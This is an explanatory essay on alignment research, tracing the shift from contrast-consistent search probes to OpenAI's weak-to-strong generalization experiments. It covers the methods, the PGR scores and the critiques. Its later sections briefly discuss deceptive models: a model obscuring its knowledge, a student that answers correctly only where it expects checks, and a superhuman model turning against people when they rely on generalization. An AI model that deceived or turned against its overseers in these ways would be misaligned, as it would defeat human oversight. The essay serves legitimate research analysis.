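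Both texts in a contrast pair end with the same added word, so a simple detector for "Banana" would give them the same reading and score poorly on consistency. The final answer also depends on the difference between the two readings, so the probes must have found a direction that combines the word with the answer, such as "positive and Banana, or negative and Shed".

Nobody would add such words to a real dataset, so the researchers next used a person's opinion. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies, and gave her opinion of the review, which the researchers had chosen at random. The unsupervised probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's tone. Supervised probes still predicted the tone well, so the activations did contain that information.

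These probes may not have found a representation of what Alice believes. The researchers noted that the feature might only track whether the two verdicts in the text match. The prompt also stated that everyone agrees with Alice, which gave a text-predicting model evidence that the next speaker would agree with her too.

In a subtler experiment, the prompt did not include Alice's opinion of the text being classified. The task was to identify the topic of a passage, and the prompt began with examples answered by Alice. She answered correctly unless the topic was a company, in which case she deliberately answered wrongly because she disliked capitalism. The probes then had to classify new passages, half of which were about companies.

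On the company passages, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given, though the same probes were accurate on other topics. The probes differed only in their random starting points, so these determined whether a probe gave the correct answer or Alice's. CCS had therefore found features that disagree about particular questions, which Roger's tests had not shown. The other unsupervised methods were less affected and stayed accurate on the company passages.

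The wording of the prompt mattered even without deliberate distractions. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, CCS and the other unsupervised methods did poorly on Chinchilla with a standard prompt but better with one that asked for literal answers and warned against popular myths. The pattern was less consistent on the other models. Still, someone using CCS on questions without known answers would have no principled way to choose between the prompts.

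Burns had expected a model to represent only a few truth-like features. Critics had doubted this since December 2022, when Huben suggested that a model's ability to play many roles could produce many such features. Farquhar and colleagues also thought there would be many, because representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe would help a model predict internet text. Their experiments show that CCS can choose the wrong feature and that the choice can depend on chance, but they don't show how many such features a model has.

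Supervised methods would need accurate human labels even for models that know more than people do. The researchers left open whether this problem would be harder to solve than those of unsupervised methods, so they did not recommend simply returning to labels.

### From Berkeley to the Superalignment team

Burns was a PhD student at Berkeley when he wrote the CCS paper with Haotian Ye, Dan Klein and Jacob Steinhardt. By July 2023 he was at OpenAI, which had just announced its Superalignment team. The team aimed to work out within four years how to align AI systems much smarter than people, and OpenAI committed 20 percent of the computing power it had already secured to the effort. Jan Leike led the team with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. They planned to build a roughly human-level AI system that could do alignment research, and then have it work on aligning the smarter systems.

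In Filan's interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike said that OpenAI had recently started a team on generalization and that Burns was "spearheading" it. The team wanted to know how to get models to generalize from easy tasks, which people can supervise, to hard tasks, which people struggle to supervise.

The experiments Leike described differed slightly from those the team published in December. In the earlier version, the researchers split existing datasets into easy and hard problems, counting a problem as easy if a small model got it right. They then looked for ways to raise a large model's accuracy on the whole dataset. In the published version, the small model supplies the large model's labels, including incorrect ones. Burns and colleagues kept the earlier idea as a variation called easy-to-hard generalization.

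The interest in generalization also came from Leike. He told Filan that he had originally wanted to avoid relying on models to behave well on unfamiliar kinds of tasks, because neural networks often do this badly and nobody understands well how they generalize. He had become interested in what would be possible if people did understand it, a question he said Sutskever had also raised often.

Leike also compared generalization with reading a model's beliefs from its internals. He said that RLHF rewards answers that sound true to people, whereas good generalization might draw out what the model itself takes to be true, though the team had not yet shown this. Interpretability tools for studying a model's internals might do this too, but he thought that could be fundamentally harder. A researcher who found a belief inside the model might not know whether it was the best the model could produce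 or the belief of some smart person the model was representing.

Farquhar and colleagues later demonstrated the same problem with Alice. Leike's comment may be the closest thing to an explanation from within the team for moving away from probes. But he wasn't speaking for Burns, and he was talking about interpretability in general, without mentioning CCS. He also still considered interpretability a natural way to look for lies.

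### What explains the change

The order of events limits what the criticism could have caused:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | Burns and his Berkeley co-authors release the CCS paper, and Burns publishes his companion post |
| March 2023 | Roger publishes his tests |
| May 2023 | Emmons argues that contrast pairs drive the results |
| July 2023 | Leike tells Filan that Burns is leading the new generalization team |
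| December 14, 2023 | Burns and colleagues release "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" |
| December 15, 2023 | Farquhar and colleagues release their proofs and experiments |

The paper by Farquhar and colleagues appeared a day after "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" and more than four months after Leike described the generalization work, so its publication can't explain the change of direction. Burns did see the arguments before then, since Farquhar and colleagues thanked him for discussions and comments on drafts, but they didn't say when those took place.

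The earlier criticism could have influenced Burns. Roger thanked him and Ye for answering many questions about their work, and Burns gave Emmons feedback before Emmons published, so he knew of both sets of doubts by the time Leike described the new team. But he may not have changed direction because of them, and the CCS side's reply to Roger was largely optimistic about developing the method further.

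Burns has explained why he liked the new design, but not why he stopped working on the old one. In a December 2023 talk presenting the weak-to-strong work, shortly before the paper came out, he said that theoretical alignment research addresses the problems of future systems but lacks feedback from experiments, while most experimental research has that feedback but covers only the problems of current systems. He wanted experiments that resemble the future problem closely enough for the results to carry over. Having a small model supervise a large one reproduces one feature of that problem, because the supervisor is less capable than the model it supervises.

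He had made much the same case for CCS a year earlier, in 2022. He expected human feedback to fail on superhuman models, so he left it out of his experiments to make them more like that future situation. In 2023 he pursued the same aim by training models on unreliable labels and measuring the effect.

In the 2023 paper, Burns and colleagues wrote that prompting encourages a model to predict human text, whereas fine-tuning encourages it to output what it knows, however it came to know it. This explains why they preferred fine-tuning to prompting, but not why they chose it over CCS, which doesn't rely on a model's answers to prompts either.

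On a selection of language tasks, linear probes trained on correct labels averaged 72 percent accuracy, while fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels averaged 82 percent. The models' final activations therefore did not represent the best solution in a fully linear way. Burns and colleagues noted that if linear probes had been good enough, researchers could have focused on them and searched far fewer possibilities. They didn't say whether they learned this before or after choosing fine-tuning. They still used probes to try out ideas quickly, including two of the paper's main methods.

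The acknowledgments show that people from the earlier debate were still involved. Burns and colleagues thanked Christiano and Steinhardt for technical insights and discussions, and Christiano and Roger for comments on drafts. Burns separately thanked Christiano, Steinhardt and Dan Hendrycks, another earlier collaborator, for "many formative discussions over the years". Christiano had told Burns in December 2022 that using whatever labels people have could only help, and had earlier proposed experiments on whether honesty generalizes. The new program fits both suggestions well, so it is reasonable to infer some influence, but the acknowledgments give no details of anyone's advice.

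The move to OpenAI probably mattered as well. Burns now had access to a family of models related to GPT-4 and colleagues who could fine-tune them. His new team also needed a way to train an AI to do research, and a probe doesn't provide one because it leaves the model unchanged. This too is an inference from his circumstances, since neither Burns nor Leike gave the move as a reason.

There is better evidence that Burns kept his original aim. When he spoke at the OpenAI Forum in February 2024, his biography still listed unsupervised methods for making language models honest among his research interests, alongside weak-to-strong generalization. Asked about the limits of weak supervision, he said one could see the work as an attempt to make the model honest by getting it to report what it already knows.

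## December 2023: training a strong model on a weak model's labels

Burns and colleagues studied how humans might supervise superhuman systems by using a small language model in place of the human and a large one in place of the superhuman system. The small model labeled a set of questions, getting some wrong, and the researchers fine-tuned the large model on those labels. If the large model then answered better than the small one, they called this weak-to-strong generalization.

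With unlimited data, a large model trained on a supervisor's labels should learn to copy that supervisor perfectly, including its mistakes. The team hoped that the labels would instead draw out what the large model already knew. In his December 2023 talk, Burns said that both outcomes seemed natural to him and that it was extremely unclear which to expect.

The analogy makes experiments quick because researchers can try it with any pair of models and any task that has an answer key, without recruiting people to write labels. The key also lets them check the student on the questions its supervisor got wrong. Nobody would have such a key for a task that only a superhuman system can do.

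### Three training runs and a score

For each language task, the researchers divided the training data in half and carried out three training runs:

1. They fine-tuned a small model, the weak supervisor, on the correct labels for the first half. It then predicted the answers for the second half, and these predictions became the weak labels.
2. They fine-tuned a large model, the strong student, on the second half with the weak labels in place of the correct ones.
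3. They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its performance is the strong ceiling, an estimate of what the large model can do when it applies everything it knows to the task.

They tested all three models on new questions and combined the results into a score called performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

PGR is 0 if the student performs as well as its supervisor, 1 if it matches the ceiling, and negative if it does worse than its supervisor.

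In an experiment on image classification, for example, the supervisor classified 56.6 percent of the test images correctly, the student 64.2 percent and the ceiling model 74.9 percent:

PGR = (64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6) = 7.6 / 18.3 ≈ 0.42

The student closed 42 percent of the gap, though its accuracy rose by less than 8 points. PGR measures each student against its own ceiling, so a less accurate student can have a higher score. With the same supervisor, a different student reached 60.7 percent accuracy, but its ceiling was 63.7 percent, so its PGR was 0.58. The score also becomes unstable when the ceiling is barely above the supervisor, because the formula divides by a small number. Researchers kept using it anyway, and *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) starts from the same three runs and formula.

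The language models all came from the GPT-4 family. They shared an architecture and a pretraining dataset, but pretraining the largest, GPT-4 itself, took about ten million times as much computing power as pretraining the smallest. None had any training beyond pretraining. A "GPT-2-level" supervisor is a small member of the family with roughly GPT-2's ability, since the family doesn't include the actual GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5.

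While developing their methods, the team repeatedly checked students against the correct answers. This could have produced methods that happened to suit those tests, so they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of development.

### Fine-tuning on weak labels alone

The researchers began with naive fine-tuning, their term for training the student only to match the weak labels. They tried it on three kinds of task.

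The language tasks came from 22 public datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and the tone of a text. The researchers turned every task into a choice between two labels. For instance, they split each multiple-choice question into several examples, each with one candidate answer, and the model had to judge whether that answer was correct. They used equal numbers of each label, so guessing would give 50 percent accuracy.

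The chess task used puzzles from the website Lichess. The model read the moves of a game so far and had to produce the best next move. The weak label was the supervisor's most likely move.

In the third task, reward modeling, the model had to predict which of two assistant replies people would prefer. In RLHF, developers train a reward model on such comparisons and then train the assistant to write replies that the reward model scores highly. The comparisons for this task came from OpenAI's private ChatGPT data.

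| Task | Share of the gap recovered | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | More than 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | The share rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 40% when the two models are close in size | The share falls |
| Reward modeling | About 10%, almost never above 20% | The share stays low |

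Students beat their supervisors in nearly every combination of models and tasks, even though the training pushed them to imitate those supervisors. The margin varied widely.

Burns and colleagues give two different figures for wide gaps between supervisor and student on the language tasks. In their introduction, they report that GPT-4 typically recovers about half of the performance gap when a GPT-2-level model supervises it. In their detailed results, they report a median of about 25 percent for the smallest supervisor and the largest student. The smallest supervisor might be weaker than GPT-2 level, but they use both descriptions when reporting the same result for their best method, nearly 80 percent, which suggests they mean the same supervisor. "About half" is therefore safer as a summary of what large students usually recovered than as the result for the widest gap.

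PGR can be positive even when weak labels have made a model worse at the task, because it compares a student with its supervisor and not with the same model before fine-tuning. The chess models had seen games in pretraining, so the large ones could solve some puzzles without any fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on labels from very weak supervisors, some models did worse than they had before.

Reward modeling is the closest of the three to how developers align assistants, and it had the worst results. The team hoped eventually to draw out a strong model's judgment of whether an action is safe or a statement is true, and use it as a reward model for training other systems. Such a reward model would also have to keep working when an assistant learns to exploit its errors. The team measured only how accurately the reward models predicted preferences, and did not train an assistant with them.

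In December 2023, Burns and colleagues concluded that naive RLHF "will likely scale poorly" to superhuman models. They changed "will likely" to "may" in the version for the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. The weaker wording fits the evidence better because the errors in the labels came from small models, not people.

The team also tested easy-to-hard generalization by fine-tuning a strong model on correct labels for easy examples only. For chess, they used the puzzles' difficulty ratings, which are based on how often human players solve them. They trained on puzzles rated below a cutoff, which they varied from 800 to 1,300, and tested on puzzles rated 2,000 or higher. Training on easy puzzles improved the model's average over all puzzles, but on the hard ones it did about as well as before fine-tuning, or slightly worse. Results were better on the language tasks, where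 large models often did well after training only on easy examples. But for these tasks the team had to judge difficulty by other models' performance or GPT-4's estimates, and neither is a dependable guide to what people find hard.

### Crossing the gap in smaller steps

On chess, students recovered more of the performance gap when their supervisors were close to them in size. Burns and colleagues therefore tried to bridge a large difference in size in several steps. A small model labeled puzzles for a somewhat larger one, which then labeled new puzzles for a still larger one, and so on. They called this bootstrapping, after an older idea in alignment research that people would first align a slightly superhuman system, then use it to help align a smarter one.

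An invented example shows why this could help. Suppose the smallest model solves 20 percent of the puzzles, and three larger models have ceilings of 40, 60 and 80 percent. If training the largest model directly on the smallest model's labels recovers a tenth of the gap, the largest model reaches 20 + 0.1 × 60 = 26 percent. If each model instead learns from the next smaller one and recovers half of its gap, accuracy rises from 20 to 30 percent, then to 45, then to 62.5.

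In the experiment, the researchers put two intermediate models between the supervisor and the final student and used 50,000 new puzzles for each step. PGR improved, especially for the larger students. With bootstrapping, accuracy kept rising as students grew, whereas it had leveled off with naive fine-tuning.

In preliminary tests, bootstrapping helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all on reward modeling. Burns and colleagues suspected that small steps have no particular advantage on these tasks. On the language tasks, students recovered a larger share of the gap when it was wide than when it was narrow, and on reward modeling the share hardly depended on the size of the gap. Burns and colleagues also left open whether training models on one another's output over several rounds would degrade them, which other researchers call model collapse.

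### Training on the task's text first

Reward modeling might go badly because human preferences between replies aren't very salient to a pretrained model. The team uses "salience" to mean how readily a concept is available in a model's representations. Earlier research had found that a model trained to predict the text of online reviews learns to represent their tone clearly without any labels. Burns and colleagues tried something similar with conversations.

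Before using any weak labels, they trained the student to predict the text of the ChatGPT conversations in their dataset, a step they called generative fine-tuning. They left out people's ratings and included the replies that people had ranked worst, so that the choice of text would not reveal which replies were better. They then fine-tuned the student on the weak labels as before.

This extra step also improves a model later trained on correct labels, so the researchers applied it to the ceiling model too and measured PGR against the higher ceiling. PGR still rose by about 10 to 20 percentage points.

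That left most of the gap unrecovered. The researchers could raise PGR to between 30 and 40 percent by also stopping each student's training when it was most accurate. But they needed the correct labels to find that point, so they described this as cheating and used it only to show what better timing might achieve. Some replies in the conversations may also have come from people or stronger models. The student would then have read better answers than its supervisor could have given, which would make the gain look larger than it should.

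The team tested generative fine-tuning only on reward modeling, though it could in principle apply to any task. A separate experiment on some of the language tasks suggests that training on weak labels can also make a task more salient to the model. A linear probe trained on correct labels reached 78 percent accuracy when the model had first been fine-tuned on weak labels, compared with 72 percent without that fine-tuning. The probe was also noticeably more accurate than a student trained only on weak labels. The student's activations therefore contained more information about the correct answers than its output did, but the researchers used correct labels to extract it.

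### Rewarding the student's own predictions

The biggest improvement on the language tasks came from the confidence loss, an added training term that rewards the student for trusting its own predictions, even against the weak labels. (CCS has a term with the same name but a different formula.) The full loss for an example *x* is:

loss = (1 − *α*) · CE(*f*(*x*), *f*_w(*x*)) + *α* · CE(*f*(*x*), *f̂*(*x*))

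*f*(*x*) is the probability the student gives to the label "true", and *f*_w(*x*) is the supervisor's probability. *f̂*(*x*) is the student's own prediction after rounding, which is 1 if *f*(*x*) is above a threshold *t* and 0 otherwise. The weight *α* sets how much the student's own prediction counts. CE is cross-entropy, a standard measure of how far a prediction *p* is from a target *q*:

CE(*p*, *q*) = −*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*)

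For a fixed target, cross-entropy is lowest when *p* equals *q*. Because *q* enters the formula only as a multiplier, the two terms of the loss combine into one, CE(*f*(*x*), target), with:

target = (1 − *α*) · *f*_w(*x*) + *α* · *f̂*(*x*)

So the student trains toward a mixture of its supervisor's answer and its own. Suppose the supervisor gives a statement a 0.3 chance of being true, the student gives it 0.8, and the threshold is 0.5. The student's rounded prediction is then 1, and the target depends on *α*:

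| Weight *α* | Target | Effect on the student's 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (naive fine-tuning) | 0.3 | Pulls it toward "false" |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | Makes it less sure but still favors "true" |
| 0.75 | 0.825 | Makes it slightly surer of "true" |

The researchers raised *α* steadily from zero over the first 20 percent of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. Early in training, there is little reason to rely on a student's own predictions because it hasn't yet learned the task well.

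When *α* is 0.75, the target is at least 0.75 if the student's rounded prediction is "true" and at most 0.25 if it is "false". The weak label can shift the target within those ranges but can't move it across 0.5, however sure the supervisor is. This suggests that the weak labels influence the student most early in training, while *α* is still low.

The researchers chose the threshold *t* separately for each batch of training examples so that exactly half of the student's predictions fell above it. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, a student that slightly favored "true" could round nearly all its predictions to 1 and train itself to call every statement true. This balancing made little difference for most models and datasets, but it helped a lot in a few cases.

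The researchers could choose half because they had arranged for half of the examples to be true. For an unbalanced task, they suggested estimating the share of true examples from the weak labels. The balancing is practical only when there are a few possible answers, so this version of the method doesn't carry over to tasks such as writing text or code.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent. On many datasets the student recovered almost the whole gap. In his talk, Burns described supervisors with about 60 percent accuracy producing students with more than 80 percent. In OpenAI's announcement, Burns and colleagues wrote that GPT-4 trained with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Part of the gain came because students copied fewer of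 their supervisors' mistakes.

The method had clear limits even on the language tasks. Burns said it brought large improvements on about three quarters of them. It did slightly worse than naive fine-tuning for smaller students, and it often failed to help when the two models were close in size. It also did little on datasets where larger models do worse even with correct labels, and it didn't work for reward modeling on ChatGPT preference data, the task the team cared about most.

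EleutherAI, a research group that works with open models, later repeated the experiment with much smaller models. A model with half a billion weights supervised one with 8 billion. The student beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets where there was a gap to recover, so the basic effect does not depend on OpenAI's private models. The confidence loss did better than the ordinary loss on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average improvement was small enough to be due to chance (*p* = 0.135). This is consistent with the original result, since EleutherAI estimated that the confidence loss had also made little difference in OpenAI's experiments at that scale.

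Burns and colleagues tried about ten other methods and found none that helped consistently. Several were standard ways to keep a model from fitting its training labels too closely, such as limiting how much fine-tuning can change the weights. They also tried training only on the weak model's most confident labels. This helped when the weak labels were very poor, around 60 percent accurate, but not once accuracy reached 70 to 80 percent.

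None of the team's methods worked on all three kinds of task. The figure of nearly 80 percent is a 2023 result for language tasks with two possible answers. In Anthropic's later *Automated Alignment Researchers*, AI agents reached a higher PGR of 0.97 with small open models.

People also can't use a high PGR in an experiment to decide when to trust a student whose answers they can't check. Someone in Burns's audience asked how anyone without an answer key would know that a model had generalized as its supervisors intended. Burns suggested looking for other ways the model could have generalized from the same labels. If several fit equally well but give very different answers to new questions, he said, people probably shouldn't trust any of them. He had not tested this idea. EleutherAI drew a stricter conclusion from its own experiments, that people would need a source of correct answers more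 reliable than ordinary human supervision.

### Answers the models may have seen in pretraining

The large models in these experiments were pretrained on a great deal of human writing, which probably included questions much like the test questions. One of the 22 datasets, SciQ, consists of simple science questions, and the pretraining data very likely contained similar ones with their answers. Burns and colleagues called this problem pretraining leakage. It may be easy to elicit human-level answers from a model trained on so many of them. A future system might learn things that no person has written down, for example through reinforcement learning, and that knowledge could be harder to elicit. If so, the PGR figures for language tasks are too optimistic.

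Experiments with prompting suggest that the language tasks were fairly easy for the largest models. On seven of the tasks, the researchers compared fine-tuning on correct labels with prompting that included five correctly labeled examples. Prompting did poorly for most model sizes, but on many tasks it worked about as well as fine-tuning for the largest models. When an audience member asked whether GPT-4 might do better if the weak labels were ignored, Burns answered that asking the model directly was competitive for models as large as GPT-4, but much worse than weak-to-strong training for smaller ones.

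Prompting became less accurate when the five examples had weak labels instead of correct ones. With the largest students, it could still match or beat naive fine-tuning on weak labels, though fine-tuning with the confidence loss generally did better. The team conjectured, but did not test, that leakage helps prompting more than it helps fine-tuning, because a prompt works well when it resembles text the model has seen.

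To test whether the effect depends on leakage, the researchers ran an experiment with images. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The two students used models from DINO, a family of vision models pretrained on images without any labels, so their pretraining could not have included the answers. The researchers left the DINO models unchanged and trained a linear probe on each model's activations, using AlexNet's labels for 40,000 ImageNet images. They tested the probes on 10,000 others. The students still recovered 42 percent (the 0.42 in the worked example) and 58 percent of the gap.

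This experiment shows that a student can outdo its supervisor without having seen human answers in pretraining. It is less informative about superhuman knowledge, because people chose ImageNet's categories and can recognize them, and a model that groups images by how they look may arrive at similar categories by itself. It doesn't show whether weak labels could draw out a concept that people don't have. Burns and colleagues presented it as a proof of concept and asked for a more systematic study.

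Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tracked the effect across pretraining using hundreds of saved copies of two families of open language models, Pythia and OLMo. Students from early in pretraining failed to beat their supervisors. Students began to succeed fairly abruptly later in pretraining, and their success tended to come with clearer linear representations of concepts in the activations. But a model that has trained for longer has also read more text that resembles the tests, so these results can't show whether the improvement came from better representations or from leakage. The DINO experiment can distinguish the two, but only for images.

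## What the new program kept and what it gave up

Both of Burns's programs assume that a capable model already has the knowledge people want, so the task is to extract it. For example, Burns and colleagues wrote in 2023 that a model that can write complicated code should also understand whether that code does what the user asked.

Burns and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that a CCS probe can work only if the model is able to tell whether a statement is true and does so while processing the text. A model might have this ability without using it on a given prompt. Fine-tuning makes this less of a problem, because training can lead a model to work out something it would otherwise have ignored.

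The main differences between the programs are:

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Training signal | Consistency between a statement and its negation | A weaker model's labels, some of them wrong |
| What training changes | A small probe | The whole model, in most experiments |
| Target | Truth | Any task with an answer key |
| Lower comparison | The model's own answers to prompts | The supervisor |
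| Upper comparison | A probe trained on correct labels | The same model fine-tuned on correct labels |

### Assumptions the programs share

In both programs, researchers expected the right concept to be salient in the model's representations. Part of the evidence in 2022 was that CCS sometimes did well after training on a single contrast pair, though results varied a lot between datasets. In 2023, the team used salience to explain when weak labels should work, but they listed "What is a good definition of 'salience'?" among their open questions. Without a definition, researchers may reason in a circle, calling a concept salient because their method found it and then using its salience to explain why the method worked.

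Neither program deals with a model that hides what it knows. Burns assumed in 2022 that the model would not try to obscure its representations. The 2023 team assumed that a model with only pretraining could be highly intelligent without having long-term goals, and so would not deceive its trainers. They wrote that researchers should test this assumption or find ways to make it true. They planned to elicit the abilities of this safe base model and use them to create an aligned one, which might act more independently.

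If a model lies in its answers but its activations still reflect the truth, a CCS probe might expose the lie. Burns and his Berkeley co-authors gave this as a reason to develop label-free methods, since a model trained to please human evaluators might learn to lie to them. Weak-to-strong training lacks this safeguard because it produces only the student's answers, and a deceptive student could answer correctly wherever it expected people to check.

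The experiments in both programs used questions that people can answer, and two of the ten datasets from 2022, BoolQ and PIQA, are also among the 22 language tasks from 2023. Both teams also balanced the labels, and their methods use that balance. Suppose a feature is +1 for every true text and −1 for every false one, and "Yes" is the right answer to nine questions in ten. The "Yes" texts then average 0.8. When CCS subtracts this average, the true ones are left at 0.2 and the false ones at −1.8. The signs are still right, but a little noise could reverse them for most questions. The 2023 confidence loss has a similar weakness, because it rounds exactly half of the student's predictions to "true" unless someone estimates a better proportion. Many safety problems, such as spotting the rare piece of code with a hidden backdoor, are far from balanced.

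### Properties of a good answer that need no labels

The 2023 paper's section on future work has a shorter version of Burns's plan to identify truth by its properties. Burns and colleagues suggested that researchers could recognize the right generalization by properties they can measure without an answer key, and asked for more of them:

- **Disagreement:** the student should be able to contradict its supervisor when the supervisor is wrong.
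- **Naturalness:** eliciting the concept should not require changing the model very much.
- **Consistency:** the student's answers should fit together, whether by simple logic or when someone asks the same thing in many different ways.

The team had already tried methods related to each property, but only the confidence loss, which lets the student's predictions differ from its labels, had produced large gains.

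To make use of naturalness, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* tried several ways of keeping the student close to its pretrained state. One was low-rank adaptation, which restricts the changes that fine-tuning can make to each layer. Another was to train a probe on the unchanged model before fine-tuning the rest, so that early training would not damage useful representations. Neither did better than naive fine-tuning.

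They tested consistency by having the student rephrase each question and adding a loss that penalized different answers to the two versions. This didn't improve results on the language tasks they selected. Consistency across rephrasings is a weaker requirement than the one in CCS. A model can meet it by repeating a popular misconception in every wording, or by always calling both a statement and its negation true. The team didn't report trying the negation rule. They said they had not tuned these methods carefully, so the failures don't rule out either property.

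The properties also had a smaller role in 2023. The earlier plan relied on them to identify the truth without labels, but now they were needed only to correct a signal that was already roughly right.

### Two terms that reward confidence

CCS and the 2023 method both include a term that makes indecision costly.

The two confidence terms solve different problems. In CCS, the term stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for every input. In weak-to-strong training, the labels already discourage that, and the confidence loss is meant to stop the student from learning its supervisor's mistakes.

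Neither term contains any information about which answers are right. The rows below show what the weak labels add by comparing the loss when a fairly sure model leans toward "true" with the loss when it leans toward "false". In the 2023 rows, the student's own answer and the weak label have equal weight (*α* = 0.5), and the rounding threshold is 0.5.

| Loss | Model gives 0.8 to "true" | Model gives 0.2 to "true" |
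|---|---|---|
| CCS, with the negation at 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 2023 loss, supervisor undecided (0.5) | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 2023 loss, supervisor leans toward "false" (0.3) | 0.71 | 0.43 |

Numbers in different rows aren't comparable, because the losses use different formulas. Within each of the first two rows, the loss is the same whether the model favors "true" or "false". In the last row, the supervisor's label gives "false" the lower loss. A single weak label may be wrong, but thousands of labels from a supervisor that is right more than half the time can teach the student which side is "true", something CCS can't learn from its loss.

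The team also tried simpler terms that are more like the one in CCS. One was −(*p* − 0.5)², which is lowest when the probability *p* is 0 or 1. These terms helped in early experiments with linear probes, but generally did worse than the confidence loss when the team fine-tuned whole models. They also gave bad results on very unbalanced data.

The resemblance to CCS doesn't show that one method came from the other. Burns and colleagues related their confidence loss to entropy minimization, a 2004 technique for learning from a mixture of labeled and unlabeled data. But in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) described weak-to-strong methods as based on confidence losses similar to the label-free techniques they were testing. This description fits the confidence loss method, which worked best on the language tasks,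 but not bootstrapping or generative fine-tuning.

### Probes compared with fine-tuning

The biggest practical change was to retrain the model instead of reading its activations. On the 2023 team's language tasks, a linear probe trained on correct labels reached 72 percent accuracy, compared with 82 percent for fine-tuning the whole model. A probe trained without labels is unlikely to beat one trained on correct labels, so a different label-free loss would not close this gap. But the team used only each model's final activations. In 2022, Burns and colleagues had found that CCS did better with activations from the middle of the network on T5 and UnifiedQA. If the same was true of the GPT-4 family, probes on earlier layers might have narrowed the gap.

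Fine-tuning the model on weak labels before probing it raised the probe's accuracy to 78 percent and closed 60 percent of the gap. The team linked this to earlier research in which models trained on biased labels gave very biased outputs but still had a strongly linear representation of the right concept.

This led them to suggest combining the two programs. Researchers could fine-tune a model on weak labels to make the concept more linear, then look for it with a simple probe. Without correct labels, they would have to train the probe on weak labels or with a method like CCS.

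The team also ran one set of weak-to-strong experiments with probes alone, leaving both the weak and strong models unchanged. The students were less accurate than fully fine-tuned ones, but the overall pattern was similar.

### What the labels made possible

Labels specify which concept people want the model to use. A label-free method finds something that stands out in the model's representations, which may not be the concept people want. Canavan and colleagues tested this with political claims that a model could sort by either factual accuracy or political leaning, and they stated clearly in the prompt which one they wanted. Most methods sorted by leaning in either case, so they did well when the researchers asked for leaning and badly when they asked for accuracy.

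Even poor labels might prevent this mistake. If a supervisor judges factual accuracy correctly 60 percent of the time, and its errors are unrelated to politics, then a student that sorts by political leaning will fit the labels worse than one that sorts by accuracy. But if the supervisor tends to believe claims from its own side, the student that sorts by leaning could fit them better. Canavan and colleagues did not test any weak-to-strong methods, so this is an inference from how the labels work.

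Labels also let the new program cover tasks that CCS doesn't naturally fit. CCS needs two mutually exclusive answers, but a chess position might have thirty legal moves. The 2023 team also wanted to elicit more than truth. They named four abilities that would help with alignment: judging whether an action endangers people, whether a statement is true, whether a response follows the user's instructions, and whether code has security holes. If an elicited ability wasn't robust enough to serve as a reward model, people could still use it to answer questions directly, much as Burns had imagined using a probe.

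The paper calls the second of those abilities "honesty", although elsewhere it defines honesty as reporting what one believes. The experiments don't measure honesty in that sense, since they compare the student's answers with an answer key. The CCS experiments had the same limitation. The reward-modeling task is even further from the original aim because its answer key consists of human preferences, so a perfect student would predict what people prefer, whether or not they are right to prefer it.

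The last gain was a common score, performance gap recovered (PGR). The 2022 paper already had most of what such a score needs, since it reported the accuracy of prompting, CCS and a supervised probe. PGR combines three such results into one number, but it measures a student against its supervisor, whereas CCS was compared with the same model's prompted answers.

### A method, a problem or a test bed

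In their 2023 paper, Burns and colleagues use "weak-to-strong" for the problem of overseeing a smarter model, the result when a student outperforms its supervisor, and the experimental setup. In an appendix about OpenAI's wider plan, they list weak-to-strong techniques alongside RLHF as ways to align the first model capable of doing alignment research.

Leike, a co-author of the paper, treated weak-to-strong generalization as a technique in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* (2023). Scalable oversight means improving the supervision itself, for instance by having AI assistants point out flaws that a human judge would miss. Leike thought either approach could solve the problem alone if it worked perfectly, but he expected developers to combine them. With AI help, people could compare an assistant's replies, and developers could use weak-to-strong methods to train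 a reward model on those comparisons. Or people could judge debates between AI systems, and a strong model could learn to extend their judgments to new debates.

Leike did not want to depend on generalization alone. Using it on tasks that nobody can evaluate requires what he called a "leap of faith". He expected superhuman models to understand when people were taking that leap, which would make it a natural moment for a model to turn against them.

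Leike saw a safer use for weak-to-strong generalization in checking other models. Developers could compare a model's claims with those of a copy trained on human labels by weak-to-strong methods, and investigate any disagreement. His list of possible checks also includes whether a model's statements follow the rules of logic and match what researchers find inside it. The two main ideas behind CCS are therefore on the same list as its supposed replacement. Leike wrote that a model that passed enough of these checks would either be telling the truth or be "an incredibly consistent liar".

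Ansh Radhakrishnan took a similar view in a post he wrote with help from researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Scalable oversight makes the supervisor stronger, while weak-to-strong generalization gets more out of a supervisor that stays weak. He saw them as two approaches to the same problem and wanted researchers to treat them as one field, comparing any new method with the best existing method from either approach. In one of his examples, a human rater asks the model to criticize both of its replies before choosing between them, then records how confident they are in the choice. Developers then train only on the choices the rater was confident in, or on all of them with an added confidence loss.

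He also explained why the two had stayed separate. Methods such as debate need a weak model that can at least follow instructions, and a GPT-2-level model can't. Research on generalization is most interesting when the gap between the weak and strong models is large. At the time, only the strongest models were good enough for scalable oversight, which left little room for a large gap.

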